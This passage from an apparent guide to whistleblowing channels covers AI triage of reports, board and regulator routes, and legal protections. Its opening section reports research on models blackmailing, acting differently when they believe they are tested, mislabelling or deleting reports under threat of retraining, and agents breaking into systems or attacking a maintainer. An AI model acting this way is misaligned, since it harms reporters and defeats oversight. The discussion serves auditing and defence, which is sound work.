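Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that these results carry over. The software developer Simon Willison called the emergency-alert scenario "particularly contrived". Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so their rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave at work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude 4 models treated Anthropic's test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories do. The models misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This supports the sceptics, but a hotline vendor may well give a licensed model another name, and a report of a cover-up can also resemble the start of a dramatic story.

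Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was a test. Artificial scenarios could therefore understate the problem as well as exaggerate it.

Newer models have improved on the 2025 tests. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports perfect scores for its models since Claude Haiku 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test reduced misbehaviour on that test and not on others. They prefer to train models on the reasons for good conduct, which carried over better. Their main comparison averaged three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, but not cancelled alerts.

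A model could deliberately bury a real report only if it had a motive and the access to do it, and if no second copy existed.

Most reports would give the intake software no motive to mishandle them. When Anthropic removed both the threat to the model and the conflict over goals, no model attempted blackmail. An employer can also avoid telling the software what will happen after it labels a report. In the labelling experiment, Opus 4.8's error rate was 74% with the sentence about training and 19% without it. But the reporter may state the consequence herself by writing that the company should switch the system off.

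Access is easier to control, though only partly. Software that cannot delete messages cannot do what Rivasseau's agents did, but a triage tool can still give a report a low urgency score using only the access it normally has.

Rivasseau also set up the simulations so that no second copy of the report would help. The injured employee wrote to a colleague who was on holiday, with his phone battery nearly empty. If the original report reaches a person however it is labelled, a wrong label causes a delay at worst.

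None of this research documents a deployed intake system deliberately suppressing a report. Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no agentic misalignment in real deployments, but agents have since caused trouble outside simulations. One published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took unauthorised actions to help each other. Neither incident involved a whistleblower. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a reporter whose complaint vanished would usually just get no reply.

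An auditor should spend most of the available time on people who can change the intake system's settings, because they commonly have both a motive to interfere and the access to do it. Guarding against a model's own bias is still worthwhile because it takes little work. Reports about AI systems are probably a small share of the total, and a person can read them all.

### Questions for a buyer or auditor

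- Who can change the routing rules, the thresholds and the model's instructions? Two people from different departments should approve each change, and neither should be able to edit the log. An auditor should ask for every change in the past year and read some of the reports it affected.
- What do the model's instructions tell it to achieve? The buyer should read them in full and remove any goal such as protecting the company from liability or reducing the number of cases. Adding a prohibition is not enough. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.
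- Which model runs intake, and where else does the company use it? Few vendors publish the first answer, as EthicsPortal found. The contract should require notice before the vendor changes models, and the company should repeat its checks after each update. Potter and colleagues got different results from Gemini 3 Flash when they reran their own unchanged set-up.
- Can the software decline to label a report? With that option, Mythos Preview's error rate in the labelling experiment fell from 86% to 4%, though Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 27% of calls. Every report that the software declines to label should go to a person.
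- What happens to a report about that model? The form should have a box for concerns about the reporting system or any other AI tool, and a fixed rule should send those reports to a named person who neither bought nor runs the software. Reporters often won't know which model a tool uses, so the company has to keep that list itself. There should also be a way to reach that person without using the software at all, since an employee who distrusts the hotline is unlikely to say so through it.

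## Setting up a direct route to the board

An employee who distrusts the hotline or the people who run it may want to go straight to the directors. US law gives employees of listed companies a route towards the board, but it covers only complaints about the accounts, and the directors can have someone else read those complaints.

### What the law requires of listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 301 works through the stock exchanges, which may not list a company unless its audit committee meets certain standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set out those standards in Rule 10A-3. Under the text in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, each audit committee must establish procedures for:

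- receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints to the company about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing
- the "confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing.

The first procedure covers complaints from anyone, including customers and suppliers. The second is for employees in any department, because the SEC rejected a suggestion to limit it to finance staff. A hotline that requires employees to give their names would not comply, even if it kept the names secret.

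The rule leaves the "procedures" largely open. It sets no deadline, does not guarantee the reporter a reply and does not require a director to read anything. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it explained that a small company and a multinational would need different arrangements. Most commenters on this point agreed. Those who wanted specific procedures were mainly consultants and other firms that provide such services.

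A company can therefore comply by hiring a hotline vendor, having its chief auditor handle the complaints, and giving the committee a page of totals each quarter. *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008) cites a survey in which chief auditors followed up anonymous allegations at 71% of companies. David Julian, who received the Deltona complaint at Wells Fargo, was the bank's chief auditor.

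The rule does not mention safety. Marta's leaking valves might become an accounting matter once the company should be setting money aside for a recall, but she shouldn't need that argument to get someone to read about a brake defect. A Delaware judge noticed the same gap at Boeing, and California now has a rule about reports to the directors of large AI companies. Most other employers can decide whether to send a warning about danger to life to the board.

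Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange may already have a broader route. In 2009 Posner, of the law firm Cooley, listed the disclosures the exchange required, including a method for "interested parties" to communicate directly with the presiding director or with the independent directors as a group. That description isn't limited to accounting, although anyone relying on it should check the current wording. The address may be on an investor web page that few employees visit. If it belongs to the corporate secretary, a member of management opens the letters.

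The funding provisions of Rule 10A-3 may be its most useful part for a direct route to the board. An audit committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers to carry out its duties, and the company must pay what the committee considers appropriate. If the board added safety complaints to those duties, the committee could hire a brake engineer without asking the head of quality.

### Four ways to reach a director

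| Design | Who can filter a report | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named director's own address | Assistants, IT staff and the spam filter | The director's time | The director forwards the report to the wrong person |
| An outside law firm or ombudsperson reporting to the board | The firm or ombudsperson, and whoever hires and pays them | Fees or a salary | The board gets an assessment without the reporter's words |
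| Automatic copies of defined classes of report | Whoever assigns the class | Setting up the rule, then directors' reading time | A wrong label means that no copy goes out |
| Periodic summaries | Everyone who drafts or edits them | Staff time | A serious report disappears into a total |

Writing to a director's own address comes closest to reaching a person directly, but messages to an address on the company's e-mail system still pass through filtering software first. A message from a new anonymous account with photographs attached looks a lot like spam. The company's IT staff may also be able to search the mailbox. A separate mail account that never deletes suspected spam, plus a postal address away from head office, would solve most of these problems.

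Controlling what the director does next is harder, as John Stumpf's handling of complaints at Wells Fargo showed. A director needs simple instructions for the first day: to keep the original report, tell nobody in the department concerned, and call the committee's lawyer. Two directors should have access to the address, in case one is on holiday or once approved the practice that the report criticises.

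An outside law firm can interview the reporter and investigate, which few part-time directors have the time or training to do. But the committee itself has to hire the firm. The SEC warned that advisers who depend on management for their pay may be less willing to address disagreements with management. For the same reason, the firm should not do other work for the executives it might have to investigate. Its contract should require it to send the committee every report in the reporter's own words, with any assessment attached. The firm should also tell reporters at the start that its client is the company, since Marta could easily mistake a sympathetic lawyer for her own.

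An ombudsperson may be easier to approach than a law firm. The ombudsperson needs to be available to all employees, unlike the one at Boeing, and needs the right to speak to the directors without executives in the room.

Automatic copies help employees who have never heard of the director's address. Marta could use the ordinary hotline, and the system would send her report to the board and the compliance department at the same time. The weakness is that the system copies only reports in a defined class, and the definition at Wells Fargo left out the Deltona complaint. The board can't notice such an omission because it doesn't know to expect a copy.

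Periodic summaries are the worst way to deliver any single warning, as Wells Fargo's long quarterly reports showed, but they are the only one of the four designs through which directors learn about all the other reports. They work better with some original complaints attached. A director should choose these, or they should be drawn at random, rather than selected by management. In April 2015 Carrie Tolstedt told Wells Fargo's risk committee that EthicsLine allegations about sales quality had fallen by 10% in 2014. Committee members thought her presentation was superficial and too optimistic. A dozen of the complaints would have given them something to check it against.

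A large company should probably use all four: automatic copies for most serious reports, a director's address for employees who distrust the hotline, an outside firm to investigate, and summaries to show the overall pattern. A small company could start with the address and a lawyer the directors can call.

### How much directors would have to read

Suppose 3% of a company's 2,000 yearly reports concern danger to life or name a senior executive. The numbers in this example are invented, except those for Wells Fargo. Directors would receive 60 reports a year, or five a month. At 15 minutes each, a director could read them all in 75 minutes a month, or 15 hours a year. An outside firm charging $500 an hour would do the same reading for $7,500 a year.

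Wells Fargo's audit committee met about 80 times between January 2009 and September 2016, or roughly ten times a year. A committee on that schedule would have six new reports to discuss at each meeting. Someone would have to read each report within a day or two of its arrival, since a brake defect can't wait until the next meeting.

Following up takes longer than reading. If 15 of the 60 reports each need four hours of a director's attention, that adds 60 hours a year, or 20 for each member of a three-person committee. This is a burden for people with other jobs, but a bearable one. Reports can also surge well above the monthly average. After an accident, 30 might arrive in a week, and the committee would need its lawyer's help with them. Because a surge is itself a warning, suspending the copies at that point would be a mistake.

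### Who decides that a report belongs to the class

If a handler or a program decides which complaints go to the directors, a wrong label such as "workplace conflict" would keep Marta's complaint from reaching them. A handler who works for a senior executive also has a reason to overlook a complaint that names that executive.

Marta knows that the valves go into buses, so the form should ask her two plain questions: could someone die or be badly hurt if this continues, and does the report involve a senior executive or anyone who handles reports? If she answers yes to either, a fixed rule should copy her original text to the directors before anyone labels it. The form should list the jobs that count as senior so that she doesn't have to guess.

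Some reporters will wrongly answer yes or no. A technician may answer no because she is frightened and going to the board feels like an escalation, or because she has grown used to the danger. Handlers should therefore be able to add a report to the class, but only a director who has read the report should be able to remove it.

In the example above, if handlers alone choose which reports go to directors and miss one in ten, six of the 60 never reach a director. If half of the reporters also answer yes, and are equally likely to do so whether or not the handler noticed the danger, that number falls to three.

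This route gives directors more to read. If one in 20 of the other 1,940 reporters wrongly answers yes, directors receive 97 more reports, which makes 157 a year, or about 13 a month. Reading them takes 39 hours. If one in five does so, the total rises to 448 reports and 112 hours. In that case, the committee should have its own lawyer read them first, with authority to open an investigation and a duty to pass on the originals. It should also reword the questions, because so many wrong answers would suggest that employees don't understand them or don't trust anyone below the board.

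### Whether directors act on what they read

The most directly relevant experiment is unusable because the journal that published it has retracted it. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described a test in which 83 experienced audit committee members each considered an allegation that executives had misreported the company's finances. The whistleblower was either anonymous or named, and the allegation posed either a high or a low threat to the director's own reputation. The directors rated how credible the allegation was and decided how much to spend on investigating it. The paper reported that they believed anonymous reports less and gave them fewer resources, and that the threat to their reputation also affected both decisions.

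Hunton had produced the data, and he did not supply evidence to support them when asked. His university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Rose himself had asked for the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). The experiment is therefore no evidence either way about whether directors treat anonymous reports fairly.

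Readers may still come across the finding, for example in *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), a University of New Hampshire press release that predates the retraction. The finding can also remain in other research. Meckfessel and Moehrle (2017), in *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature*, point out that Hunton's retractions affect later papers that relied on his results.

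Guthrie adapted the case from Hunton and Rose and gave it to 47 chief auditors and 47 of their deputies. She concluded that her participants might be more diligent than audit committee members. That comparison has to be discarded because it relies on Hunton's data, but the results for her own participants don't depend on it.

Her participants also found anonymous reports less credible than named ones, but they did not assign significantly different resources to them. Their comments suggested that they had deliberately set their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully. This is encouraging, but imaginary money is easier to spend than real money, and participants may have wanted to look thorough to the researcher. With 94 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

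Guthrie also varied the type of wrongdoing. In one version, someone had exploited serious weaknesses in controls that the auditors had already evaluated, which reflected badly on the auditors. In the other, the person had got around the controls. Participants found the first version less credible. The 2008 summary, which covered 94 participants, found no significant difference in the resources they gave each version. *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), the published article, covers 79 participants and reports that they gave the less credible version more resources. Because these two results conflict, the finding about credibility is firmer than either finding about resources.

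A channel that lets the recipient ask questions may reduce doubts about anonymous reporters. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) describes an online experiment in which investigators found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than identified ones when communication went only one way. When they could exchange messages with the whistleblower, the gap was no longer significant. The investigators spent similar amounts on both kinds of report.

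These experiments tested auditors and investigators, so we don't yet know how directors behave. It seems sensible to plan for directors who discount what they read, as Julian did. The route should let directors send questions to an anonymous reporter, and they should record what they decided about each report and why.

Directors should also run the first check whether or not they believe the reporter. A director who doubts Marta can still have an engineer from outside the plant test a few valves cold. The test costs little and gives the same result whoever wrote the report.

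### Flooded directors and bypassed managers

Directors could manage the sixty reports a year in the example above, and even 157. This mostly addresses one objection executives may raise, that a direct route will flood the board with grievances. The objection is much stronger against sending directors all 2,000 reports, most of which they could do nothing useful about. Executives may also object that a direct route will undercut managers.

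The worry about managers is more reasonable. A supervisor can often fix a hazard the same day, while a director may need a week to understand the equipment involved. Employees who get used to writing to the board may stop telling their supervisor, who could help sooner. Guthrie cites a 2007 study suggesting that an anonymous channel may make people less willing to report through any channel. This is a reason to keep counting the concerns that managers receive after a direct route opens.

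Managers can still handle a report that is copied to the board. If the report accuses nobody involved in handling it, the usual people can start work at once while a director reads the original and asks what they have found. The director should step in only if the answer is poor or the danger is urgent. If the report accuses a manager, that manager should have no part in handling it. The SEC cited a similar concern when it required complaint procedures: management "may not have the appropriate incentives to self-report all questionable practices".

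A director who looks into a report personally can expose the person who made it. If the director calls the plant to ask about warmed valves, the quality manager will learn that somebody complained and can narrow the source to the three technicians who use that bench. The director should first ask Marta, through the channel, which questions would give her away, and then leave the inquiry to the committee's lawyer or another independent investigator.

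A direct route to the board is least useful when the report concerns the directors. If the board approved the practice Marta is reporting, or the only independent director is a friend of the chief executive, she needs a recipient outside the company.

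## Reporting directly to a regulator

Marta can take her complaint to an outside authority even if her directors approved the practice she is reporting. Nobody at the company controls how the authority receives or sorts it. But a report can get lost in a regulator's inboxes, queues and routing rules, just as it can in a company's. Two long-running American systems, one for nuclear plants and one for aviation, limit this risk by having people read incoming reports.

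### How the nuclear regulator handles an allegation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants. It calls a report of wrongdoing or a safety problem an "allegation". Suppose a technician at one of these plants has Marta's problem and knows that her shift warms valves so that they pass a test. She does not have to tell her employer first. She can speak to a resident inspector (an NRC employee who works at the plant) or contact the agency by phone, e-mail or letter.

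Whoever hears her concern passes it to an allegation coordinator, who records it. The Allegation Review Board normally meets within 30 days, or sooner if the danger is urgent, to decide what to do. Under the NRC's rules, the board's chairperson makes the final decisions, so one identifiable person is responsible if the agency does too little.

Within about 30 days, the NRC also sends her a letter that acknowledges the allegation and sets out her concerns as the staff understood them. This is more useful than an automatic receipt. If the letter reads "employee disagrees with valve test procedure", she can see that it omits the leak and write back.

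Inspectors may then test the valves, or the agency's investigators may look into deliberate wrongdoing. The NRC can also ask the company to examine the problem, and the NRC then judges the company's answer. This is the weakest option because the company learns what somebody has complained about. The agency is supposed to avoid it when it could expose the worker or put the accused managers in charge of the inquiry.

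The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised the NRC, describes the rest of the process in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. The agency aims to resolve allegations within 180 days. If it takes longer, it updates the people who made them every 180 days. At the end it sends them a letter with its findings. With few exceptions, it keeps their names confidential even from the inspectors who investigate, though a worker who first spoke to an inspector at her own plant has given up some of that protection.

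If she says that her employer punished her for speaking up, the NRC may offer both sides a mediator, aiming for a settlement within 90 days of when they agree to mediate. Either side can refuse or withdraw. A settlement would cover her job but not the valves, so she should ask the agency to confirm that it is still pursuing the safety concern.

The NRC's totals for 2024 are also hard to interpret. Concerns about wrongdoing fell by 25% from the previous year, but the licensed companies had reported 48% of them. The total could therefore fall because companies reported less, even if just as many workers came forward.

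The same directive and manual still governed the programme in July 2025, when the NRC last reviewed its public page on it. The agency does not appear to have announced any software that chooses which allegations the panel considers.

### How NASA's analysts read aviation reports

Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA funds. It began after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Dulles Airport. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The FAA asked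 NASA to run one because NASA does not enforce aviation rules.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data up to the end of 2023, describes how the staff process a report:

1. They stamp it with the date it arrived.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days, assign it to a broad category and decide how much more work it needs.
3. If it describes a hazard, an analyst can send an alert, without the reporter's identity, to an organisation able to correct the problem.
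4. Analysts select some reports for full analysis and combine those about the same event into one record. They may phone the reporter with questions.
5. They remove identifying details and return the top strip of the form, which has the name and date stamp, to the reporter as proof of filing.
6. After a final check, the coded report enters a public database, and the staff destroy the original.

The analysts have at least ten years' experience in jobs such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance, according to NASA slides (2021). This experience matters as much as the number of readers, because a handler without it could easily miss the danger in a complaint like Marta's.

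The system also shows that people can read every report even when the volume is large. It received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day. If each of the two screenings took ten minutes (an invented figure), together they would take 136 hours a day, the work of about 17 full-time analysts for a whole country's aviation.

As of April 2026, a safety analyst still screens every report, and NASA says more than 10,000 usually arrive each month. People also choose which reports get the full analysis. Researchers have proposed using a language model to search the archive for examples of crews recovering from problems, but analysts have already read the archived reports.

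Few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports, 260 of them from mechanics, and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. After one alert, an airport representative in Los Angeles promised to enlarge a painted "X" that crews could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found an error in a chart and arranged to correct it. NASA chose these examples as successes, so they do not show how often recipients ignore an alert.

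ASRS has no direct operational authority, so recipients can ignore what it sends them. It does not fully provide direct human receipt, because the analysts who read the reporter's own words cannot make anyone act, and the officials who can act receive a version without identifying details. This works well for a misleading chart, which anybody can check. It works less well for Marta's complaint, because leaving out the plant and the test bench would protect her but would not tell an inspector where to look.

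The protections also favour people who report honest mistakes. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and it will usually waive the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, which NASA can pass on to the authorities with the reporter's name. A mechanic who has seen a manager order false maintenance records would be better off using the FAA's own hotline.

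### Abbott: seven copies and one mailroom

In February 2022 Abbott, which supplied about 40% of America's infant formula, recalled products from its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and stopped production there. A whistleblower had complained to the authorities about the plant twice in the previous year. The official review is *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

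The first complaint got lost at intake. In February 2021 the whistleblower's lawyer sent it to the Labor Department, which forwarded it three days later to an FDA inbox reserved for whistleblowers. The coordinator position responsible for that inbox had been vacant for over a year. The people covering the position had other duties, and one of them archived the complaint by mistake. FDA inspectors visited the plant that September without having seen the complaint. Staff found it in June 2022, more than 15 months after it arrived, because a reporter had asked for it.

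In October 2021 the lawyer tried again, sending paper copies by courier to seven FDA officials, including the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, and e-mailing the complaint to some of them and to district staff. The district staff acknowledged it on 21 October, but Woodcock did not receive the complaint until 14 February 2022. In testimony that Fortune (2022) quoted, the FDA blamed "an isolated failure in FDA's mailroom", probably due to staff shortages during the pandemic.

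Of the seven copies, the ones for senior leaders all depended on the same mailroom, and none reached them. The e-mails went by a separate route and arrived, but their recipients did not pass them on because the FDA had no procedure for sending such a complaint upwards. Three months earlier, the FDA had written into its manual that staff should treat whistleblower complaints like consumer complaints, so an insider's account of a whole factory got no special priority.

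The effect of the delay is harder to determine. The complaint had reached people who could act on it. They interviewed the whistleblower, and they began inspecting the plant two weeks before Woodcock saw the complaint. But the inspection started 102 days after the complaint arrived, a delay the inspector general partly blamed on the lack of any time limit. In those months, CBS News reported, the FDA received two complaints about infants who had consumed formula from the plant, one of whom had died. Inspectors then found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young infants, in parts of the plant that did not touch the product. The FDA could not match the samples from the plant to the sick infants, so nobody has shown that an earlier inspection would have saved a life.

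It would at least have found the bacteria sooner if they were already there, and a senior official could have ordered one. The FDA's former deputy commissioner for food told Congress in 2023 that the emailed copies should have gone to his office "very rapidly".

By April 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General had closed eight of its nine recommendations. The FDA must now train more than one person to cover the coordinator's job and must report regularly to senior leaders on open whistleblower complaints. The FDA's 2022 procedures also assign named officials to monitor the inbox and escalate cases. The auditors did not test whether those procedures work. Sending a test report to the inbox would be an easy way to check.

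### Madoff: the test nobody ran

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that mostly did not exist. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, had been telling the SEC since 2000 that the returns were impossible. He had worked this out after his employer asked him to design a competing product. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblowers, he is one of only two who definitely did not work for the organisation they reported.

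The SEC's inspector general published the official review in 2009. Markopolos's first two complaints both failed at triage. He took the first to the agency's Boston office, which didn't pursue it and, as far as the review could establish, didn't send it to New York, where Madoff worked. Boston forwarded the second in 2001, and New York rejected it after about a day.

The third attempt, in 2005, got much further. Markopolos's submission about Madoff, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud," listed about 30 warning signs. Boston staff took it seriously and pressed New York to do the same, and New York opened an investigation. The lawyers there doubted Markopolos partly because he was neither an employee nor an investor, and they suspected he wanted a reward. They focused on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser.

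This time the failure was in the investigation. Madoff claimed to be trading enormous quantities of shares, which would have left records with other firms. When he testified in May 2006, he gave the SEC's lawyers his account number at the clearing house that holds shares for brokers. He later told the inspector general that he had expected to be caught as soon as they called the clearing house. They never checked his trades there. He agreed to register, and the SEC closed the case.

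People with the power to act read Markopolos's detailed account, but it made little difference. The SEC accepted an explanation from the person under suspicion when an outside check was available, as the OCC did with Wells Fargo's hotline complaints. A whistleblower can make that mistake a little harder by naming the check. "Compare his statements with the clearing house's records" is harder to ignore than 30 reasons for suspicion, because the officer can do it with one phone call and would have to decide not to.

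### OceanGate: a safety warning in a retaliation file

David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which built the carbon-fibre submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. In January 2018 he wrote an inspection report that questioned the hull, and the company dismissed him. The following month he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles many federal retaliation complaints. Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board.

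OSHA had to decide whether OceanGate had punished Lochridge unlawfully. It had no expertise in submersibles, so it passed his safety allegations to the Coast Guard. Meanwhile, OceanGate sued him. Ten months after he complained, OSHA had not finished its investigation, and he and his wife dropped the case because of the strain.

The Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation found in its 2025 report on the implosion that OSHA had not investigated in time and that the two agencies had not communicated or coordinated effectively. The board called this a missed opportunity because early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon the expeditions. OSHA has said that it followed its normal process for a retaliation case.

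The failure was in routing, and OSHA's defence helps show why. An agency can handle a retaliation complaint correctly while giving little attention to a danger mentioned in it, because its investigators are deciding whether a worker lost his job unfairly. For the transfer to the Coast Guard to work, someone there had to take responsibility for the safety question, and someone at OSHA had to confirm that they had.

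Acting on the complaint might not have prevented the deaths. The hull that Lochridge had criticised later cracked, and OceanGate replaced it with the one that failed in 2023. An investigation in 2018 could have saved the passengers only by changing how the company built and tested submersibles, or by stopping its operations.

### How authorities put tips in order

After the Madoff case, the SEC built a central system for tips, and it says that its staff evaluate all of them. In the year to September 2024 it received a record of about 25,000 tips from whistleblowers, up from about 18,000 the year before. Two people sent over 14,000 of the 2024 tips, and two people sent roughly 7,000 of the previous year's. Without those submissions, the total was about 11,000 in both years.

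A few persistent senders can therefore change the workload more than a real shift in misconduct does. Software can group submissions by sender so that staff don't see thousands of separate warnings, but someone still has to check whether any of the 14,000 adds new information.

The FBI goes further and uses an algorithm to rank the tips it receives. According to the Justice Department's published inventory of its AI systems, the bureau's threat intake system scores tips, and people review the highest-priority ones first so that immediate threats reach field offices quickly. The inventory's description includes no error rate and no information on how long a tip with a low score can wait.

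Staff may also fail to act on a report after they receive it. In January 2018, a caller warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school. Staff closed the tip without passing it to the Miami field office, and the following month Cruz murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

AI-written tips could add to these queues. No authority appears to have published a count of them, and the SEC did not attribute its flood of submissions to AI. The clearest warning comes from software security, where volunteers and companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, ended its payments in January 2026 after a surge of poor reports, many apparently written by AI. By his count, fewer than one in 20 reports in 2025 described a real flaw. Agencies that pay for tips, as the SEC does, give people a similar reason to submit AI-written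 ones, whatever their quality.

### When a ranking becomes a rejection

If staff eventually read every tip, software that only sets the reading order is much safer than software that closes tips or sends those scoring below a threshold to a folder nobody opens, because a wrong score only delays when a tip is read.

Ranking tips by software score has the same effect as filtering them when tips arrive faster than staff can read them. In a hypothetical example, an authority receives 100 tips every working day and its staff can read 90. After 250 working days, it has 2,500 unread tips. If staff read in order of arrival, each new tip then waits about 28 working days but is eventually read. If they always read the highest-scoring tips first, the backlog consists of the lowest-scoring ones. Higher-scoring tips keep arriving, so staff never reach the backlog, even though nobody decided to reject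 the tips in it.

However good the scoring is, some tips must come last, so the authority needs more readers, a shorter first reading, or a rule that a person opens every tip within a fixed time whatever its score. The last option works only if there are enough staff to meet the deadline. NASA's five-day screening is such a rule, and it applies before analysts decide which reports deserve further work.

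Anyone judging a public channel should therefore ask how many tips were still unopened at the end of the year and how old the oldest of them was. An assurance that a human reviews the queue doesn't answer either question, because an authority could truthfully give it even if its staff never got past the top half.

### What a reporter can do

A reporter can't add staff to a regulator or repair its mailroom, but some precautions would have helped in the cases above.

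- **Choose the office that can act on the danger.** If Marta's plant were in the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would be the authority for defective bus brakes, while OSHA would handle a complaint that her employer had punished her. If she needs both, she should send each a separate complaint and tell each about the other. Some industries have specialised channels, as the EU now does for AI.
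- **Make the danger obvious at the start.** The first lines should say that this is a whistleblower's safety complaint, that brake valves for buses leak below minus ten, and that staff warm them to pass the test. The NRC's manual has instructions for letters that staff did not at first recognise as allegations, so this confusion evidently happens. A plain opening also gives ranking software less chance to misjudge the report. Marta should then suggest a check, such as testing ten valves from stock without warming them.
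- **Ask for a reference number and a named officer.** An acknowledgement shows only that the report arrived, as the Abbott case demonstrated. Marta should ask who is responsible for it, whether that person can order an inspection, and when she can expect to hear more. If the authority transfers her complaint, she needs the same details from the new office.
- **Keep a copy.** It should include the attachments, the date and proof of sending. An agency may archive a report by mistake, and ASRS destroys its originals deliberately. Marta should store the copy away from her employer's devices, and find out first which company documents she may lawfully take.
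- **Send a second copy by a different route, where the law allows.** An inspector general oversees the agency, not the company, and so is the right recipient if the agency itself seems to be ignoring her. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* covers concerns about the NRC's own staff for this reason. A legislator's office can ask the agency for a written answer, though it cannot test a valve and may be less careful with her name. Before sending anything to either, she should check that the law protects a report to that recipient.

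## Working out which legal protection applies

Whether the law protects Marta depends on who she is, what she reports, who receives the report, how she makes it, and how quickly she acts if her employer retaliates. A mistake on any of these can leave her without a claim, even if her warning was accurate. She should work them out before she reports, along with what she could win.

None of the laws below can stop an employer from dismissing someone the morning after they report. They mostly let the employee sue afterwards, which takes time and money, so even a whistleblower with strong legal protection has reasons to keep her name out of the report.

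### Five laws compared

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit committees to set up complaint procedures and protects employees who report fraud at listed companies. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act added a separate protection for people who report to the SEC. AIR21, a US law passed in 2000, covers reports about air safety. The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law. In the UK, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects whistleblowers.

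| | Sarbanes-Oxley (US) | Dodd-Frank (US) | AIR21 (US) | EU Directive | Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Employees who have reported to the SEC | Employees of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors | Employees, contractors, applicants, trainees, volunteers, shareholders and people who help them | Employees, agency staff and some contractors |
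| Subject | Fraud against shareholders, some other federal frauds, breaches of SEC rules | Breaches of securities law | Breaches of FAA rules or other federal air safety law | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product and transport safety | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to health or safety, environmental damage and a few others |
| Recipient | A supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC | The employer or the federal government | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases | The employer or a designated regulator; others on stricter conditions |
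| Manner | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief, and a written report to the SEC before the retaliation | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest |
| Deadline | 180 days, to the Labor Department | Usually six years, to a federal court | 90 days, to the Labor Department | Set by national law | Three months less a day, to an employment tribunal (rising to six months) |
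| Remedy | The job back, back pay and costs | The job back, double back pay and costs | The job back, back pay and damages | Set by national law, but it must include full compensation | Compensation without a cap |

### Who and what the law covers

Whether a whistleblower is protected can depend on how the law defines an employee. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that it also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. Aviation whistleblower law had a similar gap until 2020, when Congress explicitly added aircraft manufacturers after the two 737 MAX crashes.

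The EU Directive covers the most people. It even protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer for what the reporter did.

Marta's concern is a brake defect. UK law protects reports of danger to health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. In the EU, she could rely on the rules for product or transport safety. In the United States, Sarbanes-Oxley would help her only if the valves were part of a fraud on shareholders, and the aviation law doesn't cover buses. A 2012 statute protects employees of vehicle and parts makers who report safety defects, and gives them 180 days to complain of retaliation. The Labor Department enforces more than 20 such laws, each with its own industry and deadline, so an American employee who isn't covered by a well-known law has reason to check the others.

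### Recipient, manner and deadline

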